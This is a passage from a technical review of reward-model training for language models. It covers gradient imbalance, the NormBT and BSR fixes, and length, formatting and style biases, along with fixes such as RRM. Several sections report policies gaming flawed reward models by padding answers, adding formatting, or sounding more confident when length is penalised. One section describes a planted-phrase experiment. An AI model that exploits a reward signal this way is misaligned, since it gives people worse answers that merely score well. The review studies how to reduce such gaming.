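$$d = w\cdot(h_c-h_r)$$

where $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the vectors for the chosen and rejected responses. The gradient of $d$ with respect to $w$ is simply $h_c-h_r$. For the score layer, then, the size of the update is exactly

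$$(1-\sigma(d))\,\|h_c-h_r\|$$

The representation distance, $\|h_c-h_r\|$, is the distance between the network's final-layer vectors for the two responses. Suppose those vectors are (5, 2.0) and (5, 1.8). The update raises the score of the first vector and lowers the score of the second, so everything they share cancels, leaving (0, 0.2). This difference points in a useful direction, since the vectors differ only in the second coordinate, but it is short.

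For the rest of the network the result is weaker. The gradient there depends on how each final vector responds to changes in the earlier weights, which the matrices $J_c$ and $J_r$ describe. If those two matrices never differ by more than a constant $L$ times the representation distance, the size of the whole gradient satisfies

$$\|\nabla_\theta\,[-\log\sigma(d)]\| \;\le\; (1-\sigma(d))\,\sqrt{1+L^2\|w\|^2}\;\|h_c-h_r\|$$

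This is an upper bound, and it relies on a smoothness assumption that nobody has proved for language models. Two different texts could in principle have nearly the same final vector, yet a change in the weights could affect them differently. If the assumption holds, a pair with a small distance must get a small update, but a pair with a large distance can get a small or large one.

Measurements support the assumption fairly well. Xie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the full sensitivity and the representation distance for gemma-2b-it. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the correlation was only 0.68 at the start of training but rose to 0.93 after some training. When they grouped pairs by reward gap, which kept the prediction error nearly constant within each group, the gradients still grew steadily with distance. Among the four categories of RewardBench, Reasoning pairs had the smallest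 representation distances and the smallest gradients on average.

One example is a pair of Go programs meant to return the largest prime factor of a number. They differ by a single letter. The correct program checks whether each candidate factor is prime, while the wrong one checks the original number. Since the task guarantees that the original number is not prime, the wrong program always returns 1. A person who spots the letter will have no doubt about which program is better, but the plain Bradley-Terry model ranked the pair incorrectly.

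The formula for $d$ also limits the size of the gap to $\|w\|$ times the representation distance. If $\|w\|$ is 1 and the distance is 0.2, the gap must lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and the prediction error between 0.45 and 0.55. The model can't be badly wrong about such a pair, so the error factor never gets large enough to make up for the short distance. The model also can't become confident about the pair until the earlier layers have moved the two vectors apart, and the small update slows that down too.

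### What distance does to the balance

The earlier example has 9,000 easy pairs at a gap of 3 and 1,000 hard pairs at a gap of zero. We assume the two responses are a distance of 1 apart in each easy pair and 0.2 apart in each hard pair, in arbitrary units.

| | 9,000 easy pairs | 1,000 hard pairs | Hard pairs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | 3 | 0 | |
| Representation distance | 1 | 0.2 | |
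| Sum of prediction errors | 427 | 500 | 54% |
| Sum of errors times distance | 427 | 100 | 19% |

The hard pairs' share of the total falls from just over half to less than a fifth. With these distances, the easy pairs would need a gap of about 4.5 for the two kinds to count equally.

These figures are sums of per-pair gradient sizes. The total gradient can be much shorter, because gradients add up fully only when they point the same way. A thousand gradients of size 0.1 add up to a length of 100 if they all point the same way, but only to about 3 if their directions are unrelated. If the two responses differ in the same obvious way in every easy pair, but by a different mistake in each hard pair, the imbalance will be much worse than the table suggests. It could also be milder. Xie and colleagues analysed only the magnitudes and list the directions as future work.

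This may not be a bias in the loss itself, since every linear classifier takes larger steps on examples that are further apart. It affects reward models because they train for only about one pass through the data, and the pairs with small gradients are the most likely to remain unlearned when training ends. With unlimited data, capacity and training time, it wouldn't matter, because the best score for each pair doesn't depend on how quickly the model reaches it.

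Changing the optimiser probably doesn't remove the problem. Xie and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, where the step is proportional to the gradient. Adam, which is more common for language models, rescales the step for each weight separately, but only after averaging the gradients in a batch. By then, the pairs with large distances have already outweighed the others.

### NormBT

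The remedy that Xie and colleagues propose, NormBT, divides out the distance. It multiplies the loss of each pair by

$$\omega = \frac{\mu_t}{\|h_c-h_r\|+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and $\mu_t$ is a running average of the representation distance at step $t$. After each batch, with mean distance $\hat\mu_t$, the average changes to

$$\mu_{t+1} = 0.9\,\mu_t + 0.1\,\hat\mu_t$$

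The optimiser treats the weight $\omega$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the model could shrink $\omega$, and so lower its loss, just by spreading the vectors apart.

In the example above, the mean distance is 0.92, so an easy pair gets a weight of 0.92 and a hard pair a weight of 4.6. The sums become 393 for the easy pairs and 460 for the hard pairs, which brings the hard pairs back to 54% of the total. NormBT therefore restores the balance that the prediction errors alone would give, without favouring hard pairs as such.

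The running average keeps the typical weight near 1 as the distances drift considerably during training. When Xie and colleagues left out the running average, the average RewardBench score fell to 67.8, well below the plain loss's 72.3. Replacing the distance with cosine similarity, or measuring it between vectors averaged over all tokens, also scored below the plain loss. Only the distance between the vectors that the score layer receives worked, as the derivation suggests.

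They trained gemma-2b-it and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each: a random sample of Unified-Feedback, which merges several public datasets, and the cleaned second version of the Skywork data. With gemma-2b-it and Unified-Feedback, the RewardBench average rose from 72.3 to 73.6, almost entirely because of gains in Reasoning. Reasoning also improved the most in each of the other three settings, though other categories sometimes gained too. Llama-3.2-3B rose by 2.5 points on Safety with Unified-Feedback, and gemma-2b-it rose by 2.5 points on Chat with the Skywork data.

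| Model and training data | Chat-Hard, plain loss | Chat-Hard, NormBT | Reasoning, plain loss | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it, Unified-Feedback | 40.4 | 39.8 | 75.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Unified-Feedback | 49.9 | 49.8 | 71.7 | 76.9 |
| gemma-2b-it, Skywork | 73.4 | 73.5 | 77.5 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 78.3 | 78.7 | 67.1 | 74.6 |

The Reasoning gains are probably not due to chance in a single training run. With 40,000 Unified-Feedback pairs and five random seeds, the Reasoning score rose by 5.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1. Among the RewardBench pairs on which the two models disagreed, those that only NormBT got right were concentrated at small distances, as the theory predicts. A simpler method may achieve part of the gain. Ordinary gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update without distinguishing between individual pairs, brought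 gemma-2b-it to 78.0 on Reasoning, about half of NormBT's improvement.

The Chat-Hard result is more disappointing, because this category was also meant to test fine distinctions and NormBT didn't improve it in any of the four settings. With Unified-Feedback, gemma-2b-it ranked only 40% of the Chat-Hard pairs correctly. That is worse than chance, which means the model distinguishes the responses but tends to score the wrong one higher. Stronger updates on close pairs won't help much if the training data contain few pairs that contradict this tendency. Training the same model on the Skywork pairs instead, with the same plain loss, raised its Chat-Hard score to 73%, although its score on the ordinary Chat category fell from 95.3 to 81.3.

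Results on three harder benchmarks were positive but mixed. The average score on RewardBench 2 rose from 30.1 to 34.2. Accuracy rose from 29.5% to 32.5% on RM-Bench's hard setting, which pairs a plain correct answer with a wrong one in a more elaborate style. Accuracy on RM-Bench's code pairs stayed at 50%, which is chance, even though code was the motivating example.

### From accuracy to selected responses

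Accuracy on pairs is only a proxy, so Xie and colleagues also ran a best-of-N test. For each of 1,000 held-out prompts, they sampled up to 402 responses, selected the one the reward model rated highest and scored it with a gold reward. Choosing the best of 402 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5 from the original model, by the formula $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. Responses selected by reward models trained with NormBT had higher gold scores than those selected using the plain loss or three variants of it. Adding NormBT to the variants improved them too.

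The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on all of Unified-Feedback, while the reward models under test were trained on a sample of the same data. If that data systematically favours some flaw, the gold model has probably learned to favour it too, and a reward model that is better at picking responses with that flaw would score higher on this test. Best-of-N also does not change the policy's weights, and Xie and colleagues did not train a policy against NormBT, so there is no direct evidence yet on whether it reduces reward hacking in reinforcement learning. They also did not test models with more than 3 billion parameters. Larger models may already keep subtly different responses further apart, which would leave less to correct.

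The weight also carries a risk, because the responses in a near-tie can be as close together as those in a hard pair. The plain loss gives both kinds of pair small updates, which is useful for near-ties but harmful for hard pairs. NormBT amplifies the updates for both. With a mean distance of 0.92, a pair at a distance of 0.05 gets a weight of about 18, so if its label is wrong, the update in the wrong direction is 18 times as large. Xie and colleagues reduced this risk by using curated data and removing pairs with identical ratings, and they warn against applying the method carelessly to noisier datasets. Their warning seems well founded, since in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, the fifth of the data with the weakest preferences significantly hurt test accuracy even without amplification.

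### Why scores keep growing

The prediction error of a correctly ranked pair shrinks as the reward gap widens but never reaches zero, so widening the gap further always lowers the loss a little. With constant sensitivity and very small steps, the time to reach a gap of $d$ from zero is proportional to $e^d+d-1$, so a gap of 6 takes about 18 times as long as a gap of 3. At wide gaps, each easy pair has only a small effect on the model, but thousands of them may change it in the same direction.

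If a model already ranks every pair correctly, doubling all of its scores lowers the loss on every pair without changing any ranking. For example, if the scores in two pairs differ by 1 and 3, the losses are 0.31 and 0.05. Doubling the scores widens the gaps to 2 and 6 and lowers the losses to 0.13 and 0.002.

Misranked pairs limit how large the scores grow, because doubling the scores increases the loss on those pairs. Suppose the score gap is the same size for every pair and the model ranks 90% of the pairs correctly. The average loss is lowest at a gap of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. If the model ranks 99% correctly, the best gap is $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$. A dataset full of easy pairs therefore pushes the model towards more extreme scores than a dataset full of hard ones. The model will also apply that scale to responses unlike any in its training data.

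Zhu and colleagues analyse an extreme case of this, where some responses are compared far more often than others. Take three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once. The 1,000 comparisons give an estimated gap of about 1 between the first two responses. The other pair has only one result, so if each response has its own freely adjustable score, the loss is lowest when the winner's lead is infinite. The third response wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, a policy optimised against these scores would always choose it and receive a true reward of 0.

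In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so the training loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows. Reward models avoid infinite gaps because they can't adjust each score independently and because training stops early. *Iterative Data Smoothing* proposes gradually replacing the hard labels with the model's own predicted probabilities. The model still learns from pairs that are compared many times, but the label on a pair compared only once is softened before it can push the scores to extremes.

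Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, examined what makes the gap grow inside the network. It can grow if $w$ gets longer, if the two final vectors move apart, or if their difference lines up better with $w$. The length of $w$ was near 1 both before and after training, so much of the growth must come from the vectors. In two models with 3 billion parameters, the representation distance grew throughout training and became more uneven, with a long tail of pairs whose vectors were very far apart.

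The size of the update to the score layer is the prediction error times the distance between the two vectors. Easy pairs have small errors, but when their vectors are far apart, the distance partly offsets this. Suppose $w$ has length 1 and the difference between the vectors lies exactly along it, so that the gap equals the distance. As the gap grows from 1 to 3, the error falls from 0.27 to 0.047, a factor of nearly six, but the update falls only from 0.27 to 0.14, a factor of about two. The update keeps shrinking as the gap grows further, but more slowly than the error.

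### Keeping the scores centred on zero

To restrain the growth, Hong and colleagues add a penalty that they call batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, or BSR. For a batch of $B$ pairs the new loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[r(x_i,y_{c,i})+r(x_i,y_{r,i})\big]\right)^2$$

which is the squared average of all $2B$ scores in the batch, multiplied by a small constant $\lambda$, usually 0.001.

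The paper describes this formula as a penalty on extreme scores and gives a gradient proportional to each response's own score. That gradient would be correct for a penalty on the average of the squared scores, but the formula as written gives the same derivative for every response in the batch. If every chosen response scored 10 and every rejected one scored −10, the average would be zero, and so would the penalty, despite the 20-point gap in each pair.

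So the penalty can't narrow a gap directly, but it can stop the scores from drifting as a group. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same for scores of 106 and 100 as for scores of 3 and −3, but with $w$ near length 1, a score of 106 requires a final vector at least 106 long, compared with 3 for a score of 3. Centring the scores lets the network express the same gaps with shorter vectors. This is an interpretation that the paper doesn't prove, but it fits Hong and colleagues' finding that the lengths of the final vectors varied much less with BSR and stayed in about the same range on unfamiliar data.

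The main test of BSR used ArmoRM as the gold reward. Reward models were trained on 51,200 UltraFeedback pairs labelled by ArmoRM, then tested on how well they reproduced its rankings on new data. Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With the plain loss, Qwen2.5-3B had a tau of 0.705 on new prompts answered by the same language models as in training, and 0.587 when the answers also came from unfamiliar language models. BSR raised these to 0.720 and 0.611. On new prompts with unfamiliar answering models, it raised tau from 0.609 to 0.631 for Llama-3.2-3B and barely changed it for Qwen2.5-1.5B. BSR therefore helped both 3B models, but it recovered only about a fifth of what Qwen2.5-3B lost to unfamiliar answers.

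Two of the other losses tested help show whether growing scores are the real cause. One adds terms that push chosen scores up and rejected scores down even harder, and it did worse than the plain loss everywhere, as the theory predicts. The other, a hinge loss, stops pushing the two scores apart once the gap between them reaches a set size. This should have helped a lot if the main problem were easy pairs that keep pushing scores apart, but on unfamiliar prompts and answers it did slightly better than the plain loss for the Llama models and worse for the Qwen models. Score growth seems to be part of the explanation, but probably not all of it.

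Hong and colleagues then trained a Llama-3.1-8B reward model with BSR on the Skywork data and compared it with the model released by Skywork's developers. On RM-Bench, a larger BSR penalty raised accuracy on the hard pairs and lowered it on the easy ones.

| $\lambda$ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (released Skywork model) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
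| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The overall score doesn't change, so whether this is progress depends on which pairs matter. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier finding that accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs had the highest correlation with the resulting policy's performance, while accuracy on the easy pairs had almost none. But when Xie and colleagues added BSR to gemma-2b-it, the RewardBench average stayed at 72.2 and the Reasoning score fell by a point. *BaseReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for images and text, tested a similar penalty on the sum of the two scores in each pair, at weights up to 0.1, and left regularisation out of its default recipe.

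Hong and colleagues tested BSR in policy training, an experiment that NormBT lacks. They used reinforcement learning to train one Qwen2.5-1.5B policy against a plain Qwen2.5-3B reward model and another against a Qwen2.5-3B reward model trained with BSR. Both policies kept raising the score they were trained on. The gold score kept rising with the BSR model but stopped improving halfway through training with the plain one, which is how reward hacking usually begins.

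A second run used the 8-billion-parameter reward models and tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a policy's answers with a reference model's and the score is corrected for the advantage of longer answers. The win rate was 8.41% with the plain reward model and 9.02% with BSR. The paper reports this as a 7% gain, which is the relative increase, and the absolute difference is only 0.6 percentage points. Answer length changed much more, from an average of 2,180 with the plain reward model to 1,337 with BSR, so the BSR policy did at least as well with answers almost 40% shorter.

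## How length and style come to stand in for quality

Researchers have studied length more than any other shortcut feature, partly because it is easy to measure. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared three preference datasets in *A Long Way to Go*. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to questions. In Stack, upvotes on StackExchange decided which answer was better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, and instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs" made one of them worse. The longer response won in 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of the Stack pairs and 63.1% of the RLCD pairs.

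The skew is mild, but the reward models' scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama reward model on each dataset and had it score sets of eight responses to the same prompt. The average correlation between length and score was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. A correlation of 0.72 means that length accounts for roughly half of the variation in score. WebGPT had the smallest skew but the strongest correlation, so something besides the size of the skew must affect how closely scores follow length.

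### From a 60% skew to a wrong ranking

Suppose the longer response wins in 60% of pairs and a reward model scores responses only by which is longer. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when being longer adds $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ to a response's score. Now suppose the model keeps this length bonus but also scores substance. In one pair, the shorter response is correct and leads by 0.2 on substance. Its total reward gap is $0.2 - 0.41 = -0.21$, so the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to the longer, wrong response being preferred. If the lead on substance were 3, the gap would be 2.59 and the correct response would still rank first. The length bonus reverses the ranking only when the shorter response's lead on substance is less than 0.41.

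A reward model can learn to favour longer answers even if annotators ignore length. Suppose annotators always pick the better answer, which is longer in 60% of pairs, and the model judges substance correctly 70% of the time, with errors unrelated to length. By Bayes' rule, a favourable judgement of substance adds $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ to the log-odds that an answer is the better one, and being longer adds $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. Length therefore helps the model predict the preferred answer unless it can always identify that answer from substance alone.

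When the evidence on substance amounts to only 0.2, the longer response is better 55% of the time, so guessing that it is better is sensible within the dataset. That guess fails once a policy starts to pad its answers, as in Zhao's example.

The example also shows how a mild skew can produce a strong correlation, because correlation measures how much of the variation in score goes with length, regardless of how large that variation is. A model that had learned only WebGPT's skew would give the longer response a bonus of just 0.23, yet its ranking would follow length perfectly. The real WebGPT reward model came fairly close to this, ranking 61.5% of held-out pairs correctly, about six points more than it would have by always choosing the longer response.

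### Why models learn surface features first

Reward models train briefly, so a feature that many pairs push in the same direction has a large advantage. Take 10,000 pairs in which the longer response wins 6,000 times. The 4,000 pairs that push against length cancel 4,000 that push towards it, leaving a net push from 2,000 pairs. Suppose 50 of the pairs also contain a particular programming error, always in the rejected response. The error is a far more reliable sign of quality, but its net push comes from only 50 pairs. If the network represents both features equally clearly, length starts with 40 times the push. Length probably has a further advantage, because a long answer or a bulleted list looks much the same on any subject, whereas programming errors take many forms.

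Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward gap between the two responses in every training pair over several passes through the data. Most gaps stayed close to zero, so the models learned little from most of the data. When a model gave one response a much higher reward, that response was usually the longer one, whether or not the annotators had preferred it. They suspect that a small set of easy, length-biased pairs dominates training.

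A reward model can learn to favor a stylistic feature from very few pairs if nothing in the rest of the data contradicts it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with up to 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs and removed every example that contained a list. They then added pairs of responses that were identical except that the chosen one had a list, and tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs that differed in the same way. Without the added pairs, the model scored the version with a list higher 51% of the time. Adding pairs equal to 0.14% of the data, or about 100 pairs at most, raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

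These added pairs are more one-sided than ordinary data, since the response with the list won every time and the responses differed in no other way. The experiment still shows that a feature's share of the dataset is a poor guide to its influence. The model learns about lists from the pairs in which only one response has a list, so even a tiny group of such pairs can teach it a strong preference if the list wins in all of them.

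### Early attempts to rebalance the data

Singhal and colleagues tried three changes to the training data. They balanced length by discarding pairs until, for each size of length difference, the longer response won as often as the shorter one. They also trained on the roughly 50% of pairs on which an earlier reward model was least confident. They also added pairs in which a rejected response to the prompt was labeled better than a chosen response to a different prompt. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs, followed by the correlation between length and score.

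| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Responses from other prompts added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation with length in WebGPT and Stack, but the WebGPT model was then barely more accurate than chance. Some loss of accuracy is expected, because longer responses still win more often in the held-out pairs and the model can no longer use length to predict the winner. Training on low-confidence pairs reduced the correlation much less in WebGPT and RLCD, which is evidence that a few easy pairs are not the main cause.

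In RLCD, balancing barely reduced the correlation, possibly because the reward model was scoring something that goes with length, such as the amount of detail. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a model can come to rely on a spurious feature. The feature may predict the winner directly, or it may vary with the qualities that do. Balancing addresses only direct prediction. Both depend on the distribution the pairs come from, so collecting more pairs from the same distribution doesn't help. Their analysis covers DPO with a simplified policy whose log-probabilities are linear in the features, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it for neural reward models.

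The reward model's accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the policy trained against it. The balanced Stack reward model was 8 points less accurate than the original, but its policy's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and simulated annotators preferred them in 57% of comparisons. The benefit wasn't consistent across datasets, and the policy from balanced RLCD data won only 44% of its comparisons.

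Newer reward models still show the problem. *Patterning in Practice* trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on *Skywork-Reward*'s second dataset, which is cleaner than any of these three, but the model was still sensitive to style on RM-Bench. It ranked 87.6% of pairs correctly when the correct answer was longer or more formatted, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4% when the incorrect answer was longer or more formatted.

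### Changing one feature at a time

A correlation in ordinary responses can't show whether a model is rewarding length or the information that longer answers contain. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses counterfactual pairs to separate them, in which two responses differ mainly in one feature. The paper studies length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 prompts for each. GPT-4o rewrote an original response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The paper compares the two rewritten versions so that traces of the rewriting appear in both.

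Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote set the human preference. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which it disagrees with the human majority. A model can match people's skew and still be badly miscalibrated. For example, a model and the human majority could each favour flattery in half the pairs, but in opposite halves, and so disagree on every pair.

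The tests covered four reward models, all trained on the Skywork data, and three language models acting as judges. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people. The skew for vagueness was about 61%, and the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of both the jargon and the vagueness pairs. They preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred it about as often, and miscalibration was lowest for this feature. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The language-model judges were worse on sycophancy, preferring the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

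Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. The paper describes these as human choices, but ArmoRM supplied most of the labels in the Skywork data. Zhang and colleagues found that ArmoRM itself preferred the version with bold text 98% of the time when responses were otherwise identical.

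The link to the training data is convincing for structure and plausible for jargon. It is much weaker for length and vagueness, which were related to the training labels in about the same way as to people's judgements in the test. People disliked the padded and vague versions, so a simple skew in these labels can't explain why the models scored them higher. Averaged over the five features, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with the models' preferences. The models may have learned features that accompany length in ordinary responses, or retained a preference from earlier training.

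To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, leaving the chosen response unchanged. Fine-tuning the existing reward models took 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, plus some ordinary conversations for the structure and jargon features. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

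| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain. For length, the models chose the longer version less often but didn't agree with people noticeably more. The method may partly explain this, because the feature appears only in rejected responses. This teaches a model to penalize the feature, when the aim should usually be to make the model ignore it. Where the models already matched people, as with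 structure, training them against the feature could not help. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy, so the effect on reward hacking is unknown.

Correcting one feature at a time also leaves the others in place. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a Llama policy with 3 billion parameters against a recent Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token. The answers got shorter, but the policy expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. Length and a confident tone both raised the score, so the policy used confidence more when length was penalized.

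### Pairing responses with the wrong prompt

Robust reward model training, or RRM, tries to remove the influence of surface features without naming them. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) observe in *RRM* that both responses in an ordinary pair are on topic, so a model can rank many pairs correctly without using the prompt. If a response's advantage comes from its length or bold text, it should keep that advantage when the prompt changes. It should lose an advantage that comes from its content, since an answer about volcanoes is useless to someone who asked about tax.

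For each prompt, RRM adds the chosen and rejected responses from two other prompts to the prompt's own two, giving six responses and 15 possible pairs. One is the original pair. Eight combine an on-topic response with one from another prompt, and RRM labels the on-topic response as preferred. The remaining six contain only responses from other prompts, and RRM labels these as ties.

Suppose again that the longer response wins 60% of the original pairs. In the eight mixed pairs, the prompt's own chosen response beats borrowed rejected ones, which favours length, but its own rejected response beats borrowed chosen ones equally often, which counts against length. The longer response therefore wins half of the mixed pairs on average. Over all nine pairs with a winner, it wins 51%, and the bonus for length falls from 0.41 to 0.04. The ties also reduce this bonus, because any difference in score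 between two irrelevant answers raises the loss.

Most of the new pairs are easy to rank by topic alone, so Liu and colleagues scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its prediction was at least 0.2 away from the label. This increased the dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The filter favours pairs in which an off-topic borrowed response still scored well, perhaps often because it was long. In the resulting data, chosen responses were slightly shorter on average than rejected ones.

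Liu and colleagues tested RRM on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that reads both responses together and predicts the winner instead of scoring each separately. Its RewardBench average rose from 80.6 to 84.2. Chat-Hard rose from 51.5 to 65.6 and Safety from 78.5 to 83.9, but Reasoning fell from 94.6 to 90.6. They suggest that surface features matter less in mathematics and code. Dilution may also have contributed, because the original pairs made up only 29% of the new training set. Those are the only pairs that compare two attempts at the same problem.

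The policy results are more informative for reward hacking. The table compares policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, with and without the correction for longer answers.

| Policy | Reward model | Corrected win rate | Raw win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | Ordinary | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
| Best of 8 | RRM | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
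| Best of 64 | RRM | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| DPO | RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

With the ordinary reward model, choosing from 64 responses instead of 8 raised the corrected win rate by less than 4 points. With RRM it rose by 15 points without the answers getting longer, as one would hope from a reward model with fewer errors to exploit. Under DPO, the corrected win rate rose by 19 points but the raw one by only 2, so the main gain was that the policy did about as well with much shorter answers. ODIN, which learns separate scores for length and quality, reached a corrected rate of 48.3% under DPO, so much of RRM's advantage over the ordinary model could come from length alone.

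In another experiment, Liu and colleagues tested a feature other than length by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses in the training data. They then added it to a random share of new responses and used each model for best-of-N selection. The RRM model selected responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did, even though its training did not specify which phrase to ignore.

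The ties contributed surprisingly little. Leaving them out lowered the DPO policy's corrected win rate only from 52.5% to 51.7% and raised its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 8.31 to 8.44. Most of the benefit seems to come from the mixed pairs, which fits Singhal and colleagues' earlier finding that mixed pairs alone lowered the length correlation without reducing accuracy. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which trains on responses found by attacking the reward model, also reports that RRM's pairing is effective.

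RRM's labelling rule assumes that even a rejected on-topic response is better than one borrowed from another prompt. This can fail when the prompt asks for something dangerous, because the rejected response may be the one that complied. A borrowed refusal could then be the better answer, but RRM would label it the loser. The rise in Safety accuracy suggests that such cases did little damage in this dataset. RRM also can't help with two on-topic answers of similar style when one contains a subtle mistake, since none of the new pairs contain that comparison.

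### When people do prefer length and structure

Singhal and colleagues accept that it may be legitimate to reward longer answers. In votes from Chatbot Arena that Zhang and colleagues analysed, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160, and voters also favoured bold text and lists. A reward model with no preference for length, bold text or lists would predict people's choices less well.

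The counterfactual pairs help reconcile this with the evidence of bias. People tend to choose longer answers when the extra length adds content. When GPT-4o was told to lengthen an answer and change nothing else, people chose the longer version only a third of the time, but the reward models still scored it higher in most pairs, treating padding as if it were information. People did like the change in format itself when answers were rewritten as lists, so the reward models were correct to score the lists higher.

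Singhal and colleagues trained policies without a learned reward model, rewarding them only for producing answers close to a longer target length. Simulated annotators preferred these policies to the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, close to the 58% and 63% for policies trained with learned reward models. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave rates of only 48% and 52%, even though those answers were longer still. Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the policy learned to write more descriptive answers because the KL penalty discouraged mere repetition.

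A sensible target for a reward model is to match people's preferences between answers with the same substance, which may mean a large preference for structure and none for padding. Fixes that aim for short answers can overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared short and wordy versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems. An older reward model scored the wordy versions higher, but some of the best current models scored them lower.

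Even a preference for formatting that people share can cause problems during training, because a policy can add formatting much more easily than it can improve its content. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a Llama policy already used bold text and lists often, and DPO made it use them more with every reward model they tried, including one whose training data contained no examples of either.

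## Whether reward models can tell near-identical responses apart

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, which is a poor guide to fine distinctions when most of the pairs are easy. Suppose 90% of the pairs are easy, such as a good answer against an off-topic one, and a model ranks 98% of these correctly but does no better than chance on the hard 10%. Its overall accuracy is $0.9 \times 98 + 0.1 \times 50 = 93.2\%$. A second model that does equally well on the easy pairs but ranks 70% of the hard ones correctly would score 95.2%. A third that ranks every easy pair correctly but is still at chance on the hard ones would score 95.0%. On a test of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of either score is about 0.7 points, which is too large to distinguish the second and third models.

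Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of pairs. As a policy improves, the reward model has to compare more good answers with other good answers. If the two shares in the example swapped, accuracy would fall from 93.2% to 54.8% without any change in the model.

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes RewardBench scores as close to saturation and points to a formatting clue to the preferred answer in the benchmark's mathematics pairs. The preferred answer often puts its result in a box, while the rejected one puts it after the heading "# Answer". *Skywork-Reward-V2* compares 31 open reward models and finds that those scoring over 90 on RewardBench did not consistently do better on seven newer benchmarks than those scoring about 80. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

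### How RM-Bench isolates small errors

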